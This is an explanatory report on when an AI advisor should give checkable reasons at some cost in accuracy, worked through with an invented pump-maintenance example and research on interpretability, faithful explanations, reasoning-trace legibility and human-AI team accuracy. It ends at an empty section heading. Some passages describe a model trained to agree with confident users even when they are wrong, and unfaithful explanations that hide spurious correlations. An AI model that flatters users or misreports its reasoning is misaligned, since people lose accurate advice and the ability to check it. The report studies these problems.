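# When an AI advisor should trade accuracy for reasons a person can check

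## Accurate advice and advice a person can check

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends an answer to a person, who then makes the decision. Doctors use such systems for diagnoses, banks for loans and factories for maintenance. Sometimes the advisor reaches the answer most likely to be right through a process the person cannot follow, but could give a somewhat less reliable answer with reasons the person can check. People who build or use advisors need to know which answer the advisor should give. The choice also matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, because people increasingly have to judge the work of systems that are better at the task than they are.

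### The pump

In an invented example, a maintenance engineer at a chemical plant must decide whether to replace a large centrifugal pump, which drives liquid outward with a spinning bladed wheel. A new pump costs money and stops production for a while, but a breakdown costs more. Wear is hard to see from the control room. Beebe's *Condition Monitoring Methods for Pumps* explains that where a valve controls the flow, the valve can open further as the pump wears, so the output doesn't fall and only the power consumption rises.

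The engineer can consult two AI advisors. The accurate advisor has learned from the records of thousands of pumps and is right more often, but it answers only "replace" or "keep", and the only support it can offer is a printout of several thousand numbers from its inner workings. The checkable advisor bases its advice on readings that the engineer can take again. This time it recommends replacement because vibration has risen to 3 millimetres per second, the lubricating oil contains metal particles, and the pump adds less pressure at its usual flow than it did when new. The two advisors might also be a single system, in which case the system or its designer has to choose which kind of answer to give.

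The engineer is the *principal*, the person the advisor serves, who makes the decision and answers for it. This report calls the principal "the person" for short. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the company Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave. It uses "principal" more broadly, to mean anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, including companies that build products on the model.

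An advisor's *accuracy* is the share of cases in which its own answer is right. It would stay the same if the engineer threw every answer away. What the plant gets out of the advice depends also on the *follow rate*, the share of cases in which the person adopts the advisor's answer, and on which answers those are. With only two options, replace or keep, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The engineer follows the advice | The engineer rejects the advice |
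|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Right decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| The advice is wrong | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Right decision |

*Overreliance* is adopting advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting advice that is right. *Team accuracy* is the share of final decisions the person gets right after receiving the advice. With a third option, such as an overhaul, the engineer could reject wrong advice and still choose badly, so team accuracy would also depend on the engineer's own skill.

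Overreliance and underreliance are not always the person's fault. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine someone who is right 60% of the time alone and has an advisor that is right 99.999% of the time. Following that advisor is always sensible, but under a definition based on outcomes, the person overrelies on the rare occasions when the advisor is wrong. Fok and Weld would rather judge the strategy, by whether the person went with whichever of the two, themselves or the advisor, was more likely to be right. That is the fairer way to judge the engineer, but working out how many pump decisions come out right requires counting outcomes.

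An engineer who distrusts bare answers may ignore the accurate advisor so often that the team ends up no more accurate than it would be with the checkable one. The checkable advisor makes more mistakes, though, and an engineer who cannot tell a good reason from a bad one will let those extra mistakes into the decision.

### Legible to whom

*Opaque advice* is an answer whose grounds the person cannot follow or check. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything about it that bears on why it does what it does. On this definition, no system is opaque in itself. The developers of the accurate advisor might find out why it answered "replace" if they had a month and a laboratory, but the engineer has only until Friday. *On Humphreys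 opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) includes the time limit in its definition, under which a system is opaque if the responsible person cannot survey the steps from input to output in time.

*Legibility* is the degree to which a given person can follow the reasons for an answer and spot errors in them. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets a high standard, requiring readers to understand an answer so fully that they would notice any possible error. They must accept right answers without being fooled by wrong ones that look similar. Otherwise, the engineer turns down good advice or accepts bad advice, and smooth prose does not guarantee that she avoids either mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word more loosely, to mean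 the capacity to represent an AI agent's decision process in terms accessible to the people involved, whether or not they could find a mistake in it.

Two people can interpret the same vibration reading differently, depending on what they know about the pump. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pump at a petrochemical plant in the Gulf for which the field engineers used a fixed vibration limit of 5.0 millimetres per second. Only one reading in twenty exceeded 1.64. Suppose the pump in the invented case has the same limit and a similar history. A new technician who knows the limit sees that a reading of 3 is well below it and concludes that the advisor has made a mistake. An engineer who knows how the pump normally runs sees that 3 is almost twice a level it seldom reaches.

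Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, give a vocabulary for such differences. They distinguish formal, textbook knowledge from instrumental knowledge of how to use tools and personal knowledge gained through experience, and they classify each by its subject. The engineer may have all three kinds of knowledge about pumps and none about machine learning, while the reverse may be true of the advisor's developer. An explanation in terms of bearings therefore suits the engineer, and one in terms of the model's internal numbers suits the developer. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) argues that what counts as an explanation depends on what the reader needs, already knows and wants to do, so being an explanation is not a property of the statement itself.

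### Checking the answer and knowing where it came from

*Verifiability* is how much the material accompanying an answer helps the reader tell whether the answer is right. Legible reasons often help, but they are not always enough. Beebe notes that vibration monitoring is good at detecting unbalance, misalignment and looseness. A mechanic may be able to fix a misalignment without a new pump, so the engineer can understand the point about vibration, confirm the reading and still not know whether to replace the pump.

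Fok and Weld give a clearer example. An advisor must pick the nearest of three exits from a maze, and it draws a path to the one it recommends. A person can see that the path is valid but can't tell from it whether another exit is nearer. If the advisor draws the shortest path to each exit, the person can compare them.

Checking a reason can also mislead. Beebe describes an eleven-stage pump whose performance had fallen well below its reference curve. The crew took it apart and found no wear in the clearances between the stages, which for a while seemed to discredit the tests. Then they found that leaking water had severely eroded the seat of the balance device, the part that offsets the thrust along the shaft. Someone who had checked only the most obvious explanation would have rejected a correct warning.

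A *faithful explanation* reports what produced an answer, whether or not it helps anyone check that answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The accurate advisor's printout could be faithful, showing the numbers and the sum that led to "replace", and still be of no use to the engineer. Fok and Weld make the same point about the weights of a large linear model, which may give some insight into how the model reached a decision but are far too many to check by hand.

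Conversely, a person may be able to check an explanation that is unfaithful. Suppose an advisor arrives at "replace" from a pattern in the motor's electrical current but gives metal in the oil as its reason. The explanation is unfaithful because the oil played no part in the advisor's answer. But the engineer can have the oil tested, and metal in it is evidence about the bearings regardless of why the advisor mentioned it. People also reach conclusions by intuition and work out arguments for them afterwards, and those arguments may still be sound.

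Better decisions are no evidence that an explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful explanation with worthless content can also improve them. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights the words supposedly behind its verdict on a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the verdict is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the verdicts with nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although every highlight misreports what drove the verdict.

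Fok and Weld argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single isolated decision. They grant that faithful explanations may help someone who uses an advisor repeatedly to learn what it is good at. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also warns that a fluent but unfaithful explanation can hide a model's reliance on a spurious correlation. In the pump case, the model might answer "replace" for every machine from one supplier while giving a plausible explanation about bearings.

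### What people want reasons for

The engineer might want reasons for four different purposes, and what serves one may not serve another.

The most obvious use of an explanation is to catch the advisor's errors. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation that is a function of the model's inputs and its answer contains no information beyond them, so an ideal reasoner who already had both would gain nothing from it. People are not ideal reasoners, so explanations can still help them. An engineer with forty readings on a screen may well miss the three that matter until an explanation points them out.

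Reasons also let the person add knowledge that the advisor lacks. In Guo and colleagues' notation, the model has one set of features, and the person may have those and others. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) calls facts that influence the outcome but are not available to the model "unobservables". Suppose a contractor replaced the pump's flowmeter last week and the advisor has no record of it. The apparent loss of pressure at the usual flow may be an artefact of the new meter. The checkable advisor cited that reading, so the engineer knows which part of its case to discount. With the accurate advisor, she cannot tell whether the answer depends on the flowmeter. This use of reasons differs from catching errors because the advisor's reasoning may be faultless given its data, and the engineer only supplies a missing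 fact.

An explanation has to meet further demands when someone uses it to justify a decision to others. The plant manager will ask the engineer why production stopped for two days. If the engineer answers, "I measured the vibration and found metal in the oil," that reason holds however the advisor reached its recommendation. But "The system recommended it because of the vibration" is a claim about the system, and it is false if the advisor's explanation was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because its faithfulness has legal consequences.

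Finally, people want to learn. Suresh and colleagues mention someone who wanted a model of surgeons' future performance more to learn what makes a surgeon good than to get its predictions. An engineer who repeatedly sees which readings precede a failure may get better at judging pumps without the advisor. That benefit would show up in decisions about later pumps, so team accuracy on today's decisions doesn't measure it.

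### Language models and training by reward

Many current AI advisors are language models, and how developers train them affects which kind of advice they give. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using a neural network made of layers of simple processing units. The units are linked by adjustable connections, and the strengths of these connections are the model's "weights". Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast amount of text, adjusting the weights slightly after each wrong prediction. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) takes this standard method as its starting point.

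A second stage then shapes the model for use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which the model produces outputs and is rewarded for desirable ones and penalised for undesirable ones, which makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from human feedback, in which people compare or rate the outputs, or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the result is correct. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

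Training of this kind strengthens whatever earns the reward. If only the final "replace" or "keep" earns it, training does not favour reasons that an engineer could follow. If the approval of human raters earns it, training favours reasons that please the raters, which may or may not expose a mistake. A developer can reward checkable answers directly, but the model may then be less accurate than if it were trained only to give correct answers, a loss called the legibility tax.

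### The question and the steps towards an answer

Suppose an advisor could give either kind of answer about the pump. When should it give the one the engineer can check, even though that kind is less often right?

The first step is to find out whether the advisor has to give up any accuracy, because there is no choice to make if its best answer can come with good reasons. If it does, the next step is to calculate, using numbers for the pump example, what each kind of advice is worth once a person uses it. That calculation needs estimates of whether the person will follow an unexplained answer, whether she will notice a wrong one, and whether an explanation would help her check. Some decisions call for reasons regardless of the calculation, and for others a record of good results is enough, so the advisor has to know which kind it faces before it writes the advice. The remaining steps fall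 to developers, who can train models to give answers that people can check, train explanations on the decisions people make with them, and train and test a model's judgment of which advice to give.

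## Finding out whether accuracy has to be given up

Checkable reasons can seem to cost an advisor accuracy in three ways:

- A developer uses a simpler model, such as a short list of rules instead of a neural network, and the simpler model predicts less well.
- A model passes over its best answer for one that it can support with evidence the person can check. The pump advisor might expect a failure from a pattern in the motor's current but recommend "keep" because every reading the engineer can take is normal.
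- A developer trains a model only to get answers right, and its reasoning becomes hard to follow as a side effect. Good reasons for its answers may exist even though the model doesn't give them.

### Simple models and complex ones

The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case for complex models in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which compared single decision trees with "random forests". A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions, such as "Is the vibration above 3?", and a person can follow a small tree on one sheet of paper. A random forest combines perhaps a hundred slightly different trees and takes their most common answer. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets Breiman tried. In recognising letters of the alphabet, for example, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4%. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction,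 and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He called this conflict the "Occam dilemma" and advised aiming for accuracy first, then trying to understand the model.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a meaningful feature, such as a patient's age or a pump's vibration. She argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones on such data once someone has prepared it properly.

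One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best model a computer could learn. But Rudin also cites studies in which interpretable methods predicted rearrest about as well as standard machine learning methods.

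Her work on New York City's electrical grid is closer to the pump case. Her team predicted failures from inspection records, dispatchers' notes and cable accounts that went back to the 1890s. When the team kept the data unchanged, the methods' results differed by at most 1%. But people could read the simple models, notice mistakes in the data and correct them. These corrections improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were simple ones.

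Good simple models take work to find. Rudin describes methods that search for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where the size might be the number of rules. The developer chooses λ, the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. A developer who runs the search with several values of λ can see how much accuracy each extra rule buys.

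### Why the number of good models matters

Rudin's explanation of why simple models often do well starts from something Breiman himself noticed. Suppose a statistician wants to predict an outcome from five of thirty measurements. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident.

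The *Rashomon set* is the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If the developer will tolerate an extra error of ε, it contains every model f for which

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

If a huge variety of models are accurate enough to qualify, a person can probably read some of them, because simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely. There may be no readable model if only a handful qualify. Even with many models, this argument doesn't guarantee a readable one or provide a way to find it.

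Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that noise enlarges the set of models that are about equally good. A problem is noisy if the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two pumps may give identical readings, and one may fail next month while the other runs for years. No model can predict that difference from the readings, so extra complexity gains little and many models perform about equally well. There is little noise of this kind in image recognition, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, or in language, and Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate both fields.

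Breiman's results fit this explanation only partly. On a diabetes data set, even the forest was wrong 24.2% of the time, and the single tree was only 1.1 points worse. But on a data set about types of glass, the forest was wrong almost as often, 22% of the time, while the tree was wrong 30.4% of the time. Rudin blames some of the gap on Breiman's tree-building method, which dates from 1984 and picks questions by rules of thumb. Modern computers can search for a much better tree of the same size.

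A large Rashomon set also limits what a person can learn from a readable model. Two pump models might be equally accurate while one relies on vibration and the other on metal in the oil. The engineer can check the readings that either model uses, but neither model's accuracy shows that it has found what is wearing out the pump.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which the accuracy figures were misleading. In the mid-1990s, a project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen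 patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

The project also tried a system that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous.

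The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other patterns like it the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients, and used an additive model. Such a model scores each feature separately and adds the scores, so a person can inspect a graph for each feature. Theirs also had ten graphs for pairs of features. It scored 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern was visible in the model's second graph, which an expert could delete or redraw. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease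 or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* notes that the rules of the 1990s had not revealed the chest-pain pattern or a similar one for heart disease.

A test on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem with the asthma rule, since the rule made predictions about those records more accurate. A developer therefore has to ask whether the test cases resemble the decisions the person will make before concluding that a readable model is less accurate. The pump advisor could have the same fault if pumps with high vibration rarely fail in its records because mechanics always repaired them in time.

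### Where readable models keep up and where they fall behind

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data, but some exceptions are large enough to matter. *XNNTab* (2025) compared an interpretable neural network with XGBoost, a widely used opaque method that combines many small decision trees. On six of seven data sets, the interpretable network came within about 0.02 of XGBoost on a scale from 0 to 1. On the seventh, it scored 0.878 against 0.942. Logistic regression, which is easier to read, fell far behind on three of the data sets, scoring 0.358 against 0.974 on one of them. Whether a developer has to give up accuracy to get a readable model therefore depends heavily on which readable model they try.

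Whether accuracy has to be given up also depends on how readable the model has to be. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the graphs for pairs of features in modern additive models are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike allowed only 15 graphs, each with a single smooth peak or valley. On bicycle hire data, the typical error was 66, compared with 49 for a model with unrestricted pairs and 100 for one that scored every feature separately. Koike attributes the error of 100 to strong interactions between features. A pump model could lose accuracy in the same way if the meaning of a vibration reading depends on the flow rate. On a set of diabetes indicators, by contrast, logistic regression scored 0.825 and the best model with pairs scored 0.832.

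Opaque models have also improved. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared XGBoost with TabPFN, a large network trained in advance for use on new tables. Over 49 data sets, TabPFN averaged 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828, so a readable model that matches XGBoost may no longer match the best opaque one. But developers can use the opaque model to narrow the gap. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses such networks to choose which pairs of features a readable model should include.

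A developer has to try several readable models on the plant's own records, because a ranking can't show which one is right for them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. The same few methods tended to perform best when the task was to predict a quantity. When the task was to choose between two categories, such as "replace" and "keep", the ranking was not stable, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably predict which method would perform best.

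### Language models and their reasoning

An advisor that has to read reports and answer questions in ordinary language usually can't be replaced with a simple model, so checkable reasons would have to come from the language model itself. Two 2026 studies of models' chains of thought, or *reasoning traces*, show that accurate models don't necessarily write traces that others can use.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut off each trace that had led to a correct answer at various points, gave the opening part to a much weaker model, and recorded whether it could finish the problem correctly. *Transfer utility* is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points.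 It is high if the steps help the weaker model from early on, and low if the trace skips steps that only a strong model can fill in. They separately measured how evenly the help was spread across the trace, because a trace that gives away the answer in its first line would otherwise score well.

The most accurate model ranked second to last in transfer utility, and across the models the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39. But the researchers' summary, that the best performers rank lowest, is too strong for their own results:

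| Model | Accuracy | Rank in transfer utility (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill were almost equally accurate but ranked first and tenth. A developer can evidently have both high accuracy and a trace that weaker readers can use. The study also found that, among correct answers, scores from reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, were almost unrelated to transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ask whether the trade is inevitable or exists only because nobody has trained for legibility.

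The readers in this study were small language models, and people may differ from them. Traces with high transfer utility also tended to be long, often thousands of words, and an engineer making a decision may not read that much. Weak models were better at judging whether mathematical solutions were correct when they had traces from models with high transfer utility. For the science questions, this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for trace length, probably because a reader who lacks the facts cannot recover them from the reasoning.

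A trace can also be wrong when the answer is right. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems, in which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. All the training traces were valid. Only 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace on problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, but 31.6% did on problems with 23 operations. More than half of those invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic, so a reader could have found the mistake only by comparing the steps with the problem. For example, a step might add the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of glands in a manatee, and still give the right result because both numbers are 21.

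At 23 operations, the model answered 58% of the problems correctly but gave both a correct answer and a valid trace for only 39.7%. Someone who accepted only answers with valid traces would therefore lose about 18 percentage points of accuracy. That loss is due to the model, because every problem has a valid solution, which the program that generated it can print. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extending their figures to frontier systems, since their models had only 124 million adjustable weights. But their result does show that an answer can be correct even when the reasoning printed above it is unsound.

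### A test for a checkable form

These findings suggest a way to decide whether an accurate answer can simply be given a checkable form:

1. Keep the accurate answer and look for evidence that the person could check, such as an oil test. If the model didn't use that evidence, the advisor must present it only as support for the answer.
2. Check every step against the facts of the case. Then give the evidence without the answer to someone who knows about as much as the person does. If they reach the same answer, the advisor can attach the evidence and lose no accuracy.
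3. If a language model fails at this, find out whether another writer can do it, because the fault may lie in the model's training. Developers can, for example, have one model solve the problem and another explain the solution.
4. If the advisor predicts from tabular data, fit several readable models and compare them with the opaque one on new cases that resemble the real decision. If the difference is no larger than chance would produce, use the best readable model.
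5. If a gap remains, count the cases in which the accurate answer and the checkable one differ.

Suppose that in 100 past pump decisions the accurate advisor was right 90 times and the checkable advisor 84 times, and that they disagreed on 10 pumps. Each decision had only two options, so exactly one advisor was right each time they disagreed. Since the accurate advisor was right 6 more times overall, it must have been right on 8 of those 10 pumps and the checkable advisor on 2. The engineer would have had to choose between the advisors only on those 10 pumps. On the other 90, the engineer could have had the accurate advisor's answer together with the checkable advisor's reasons.

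## Calculating what each kind of advice is worth

To compare opaque advice with checkable advice, the plant has to quantify what the engineer does with each and how long it takes her.

### Accepting an answer or working it out

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest model. The person sees the advisor's answer and its confidence, the probability it assigns to the answer being right. She either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the problem alone. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −β. Solving the problem alone subtracts a further λ for time and effort, and she gets it right with probability a.

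If the advisor's confidence is p, accepting is worth on average

p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β

and solving alone is worth

a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

Suppose the engineer is never wrong when she works alone (a = 1), a mistake loses as much as a right decision gains (β = 1), and the time she spends working alone is worth half that amount (λ = 0.5). The threshold is then 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. She should accept an answer with up to a one in four chance of being wrong, even though she would always get it right herself, because her time is worth at least as much as the mistakes she would prevent.

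The engineer ignores the advisor when its confidence is below her threshold, so its accuracy in those cases makes no difference. An advisor can therefore become less accurate and more useful. For example, one advisor might be 95% confident about 50 pumps in every 100 and 70% confident about the rest, while a second is 95% confident about 70 pumps and 50% confident about the other 30. If those confidences are correct, the first advisor is right 82.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. But the engineer can accept 70 answers from the second advisor and only 50 from the first, so her decisions are worth 0.78 on average with the second and 0.70 with the first.

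Neither of these advisors gives reasons. The second is the better teammate because the engineer can more often tell that its advice is safe to rely on. A trustworthy statement of confidence is enough to show this.

### Training an advisor for the team

Bansal and colleagues tried to produce such advisors by training. They used two artificial data sets and four real ones, about loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. For each, they trained a model in the standard way and then retrained it to maximise the team's expected utility, meaning the average value of its decisions under the payoffs above, with a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1. The results for linear models were:

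| Data set | Accuracy with standard training | Change in accuracy | Change in expected utility | Change in realised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 (artificial) | 0.858 | −0.165 | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| Moons (artificial) | 0.885 | −0.020 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| Hospital deaths | 0.881 | −0.004 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 | −0.170 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| Credit risk | 0.729 | −0.247 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
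| Loans | 0.754 | −0.015 | 0 | −0.019 |

Expected utility rose on five of the six data sets while accuracy fell on all six, as the argument implies. But realised utility, which measures how the decisions turned out, fell on all four real data sets. It also fell on all four when the researchers used small neural networks.

The two measures can diverge because expected utility depends on the model's confidence. An accepted right answer is actually worth 1, but it scores only 0.52 if the model was 76% confident and 0.98 if it was 99% confident. A model can therefore raise its score by becoming more confident in answers it already had right, without improving any decision. Bansal and colleagues tested whether poor optimisation caused the mismatch by searching exhaustively through linear models with two features, and the mismatch remained. Their work shows that a less accurate advisor can in principle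 be the better teammate, but it is weak evidence that developers know how to train one.

The credit-risk model shows that a developer could discard a good advisor by choosing the wrong measure. After standard training, its expected utility was 0.487, below the 0.5 that people would have had working alone. Retraining produced a model that was always unsure, which in effect left every decision to the person. But the original model's realised utility was 0.575, so it was well worth having.

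These experiments used a formula in place of a person. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar choice to 180 real people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. The paper starts from the term λ/(1 + β), which makes it rational to accept advice that is worse than one's own judgement. With the values of λ and β used above, an engineer who is right 90% of the time alone would accept any answer with a confidence of 65% or more. A bonus for solving a case correctly alone can cancel this effect if it equals λ/a, because the bonus she can expect to earn then just offsets her effort.

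A flat bonus on every photograph cut the share of answers that people accepted outright from 50.5% to 13.0%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many people chose to "solve" a photograph and then entered the AI's answer to collect the money. A bonus offered only where the AI was unsure raised overall accuracy to 65.3%. On photographs where people were better than the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, although people completed fewer photographs in the time.

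The plant pays for the engineer's hours. If λ is a real cost to the plant, she is right to save effort by accepting an answer slightly less reliable than her own. Holstein and colleagues use the term "overreliance" for accepting worse advice to save effort, and the term fits if only accuracy counts.

The model is also weak because it treats the engineer's trust as fixed. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) assume that people ignore advice when they feel confident, but remember whether it agreed with them. When they feel unsure, they follow the advisor with a probability equal to the share of confident cases in which it agreed with them. If an advisor contradicted the engineer on 40% of the pumps she felt sure about, she would follow its advice 60% of the time on the pumps where she needed help.

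Amin and colleagues therefore used two models, one trained to agree with people when they are confident and the other trained to be right when they are not. In simulations based on real people's accuracy and confidence, team accuracy was up to 9% higher than with a standard model, even though each of the two models was less accurate than the standard one. But the first model agrees with confident people even when they are wrong. This doesn't reduce team accuracy in the simulation, because confident people there always ignore advice. A real engineer who was confident might still have changed her mind if the advisor had pointed to a reading she could take again.

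### The pump calculation

Suppose the engineer judges 70% of pumps correctly when she works alone, the accurate advisor judges 92% correctly, and the checkable advisor judges 86% correctly. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

If the accurate advisor is about 92% confident each time, the engineer should accept all its answers under the threshold rule, since the threshold is only 70% even if her time has no value. The team would then be right 92% of the time. So the case for checkable advice depends on the engineer not following the rule.

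Suppose instead that she follows the opaque advice for 60% of pumps, and that she is no more likely to follow it when it is right. For the other 40% she inspects the pump and decides alone, which sometimes brings her back to the advisor's answer. Team accuracy is

0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.832

With the checkable advisor, she examines the reasons every time. Suppose she notices half of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones by mistake. Out of 1,000 pumps, this gives:

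| | Advisor right | Advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the answer | 817 | 70 |
| She rejects it and decides alone | 43 | 70 |

She decides on 113 pumps by herself and gets 70% of them right, or about 79. Added to the 817 right answers she accepted, that makes 896, or 89.6%. The team that uses the checkable advisor is more than six points more accurate, even though the advisor itself is six points less accurate.

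Opaque advice is better only if she follows it more than about 89% of the time. If she always follows opaque advice, the two teams do equally well only if she notices about 74% of the checkable advisor's mistakes, instead of half.

The same arithmetic shows how much accuracy is worth giving up for checkable reasons, which depends on how often the engineer follows opaque advice. If she follows it 60% of the time, the two teams tie when the checkable advisor is right 76% of the time, so that advisor can give up 16 points of accuracy. If she always follows it, the teams tie at about 90%, so the checkable advisor can give up only two points.

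### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one number at a time shows which ones the plant should measure first:

| Change | Team accuracy, opaque advice | Team accuracy, checkable advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| She follows opaque advice 90% of the time | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| She notices a quarter of wrong answers, not half | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| She notices no wrong answers | 83.2% | 84.7% |
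| She rejects 15% of right answers, not 5% | 83.2% | 87.0% |
| She is right 60% of the time alone, not 70% | 79.2% | 88.5% |

The follow rate for opaque advice matters most, because it is the only input that can reverse the ranking within its plausible range. Each extra percentage point of right answers that she rejects lowers the team's accuracy by about 0.26 points, while each extra percentage point of wrong answers that she misses lowers it by about 0.10, because the advisor gives far more right answers than wrong ones. An explanation that makes her more suspicious of all advice can therefore do more harm than good, even if it helps her find mistakes.

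Her skill at judging which opaque answers to follow matters less. If she followed 60% of them and all of those were right, the team would still be only 88% accurate.

The figure of 70% for rejected cases is probably too high, because the engineer may also misjudge the pumps that the advisor gets wrong. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the correlation between the person's errors and the model's in its analysis of when a team can outperform both of its members. Suppose the engineer, working alone, is right about only half of the pumps that the checkable advisor gets wrong, and about enough of the others to keep her average at 70%. Team accuracy with checkable advice then falls to just over 88%, and opaque advice gives better results once the follow rate reaches about 83%.

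### When the plant can have both answers

So far the plant has had to take all its advice from one advisor. If it can consult both, the choice between them matters only when they disagree, as they did on 10 of every 100 pumps in the earlier example. The accurate advisor was right on 8 of those 10, and the checkable advisor on the other 2.

Suppose the engineer gets reasons for the other 90 pumps but only the accurate advisor's answers for these 10, and she follows those answers 60% of the time. If her checking skills are the same as before, the team is right 92.4% of the time. That is better than with either advisor alone, and slightly better than if she followed every opaque answer.

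On the 10 disputed pumps, the engineer would get 7 right alone but only about 5 with the checkable advisor, because that advisor is usually wrong on these pumps and she notices only half of its mistakes. An advisor that can produce both answers should not offer the less likely one just because it comes with better reasons. Giving up accuracy on every question makes sense mainly when a developer can build only one kind of advisor.

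### Checking time and unequal stakes

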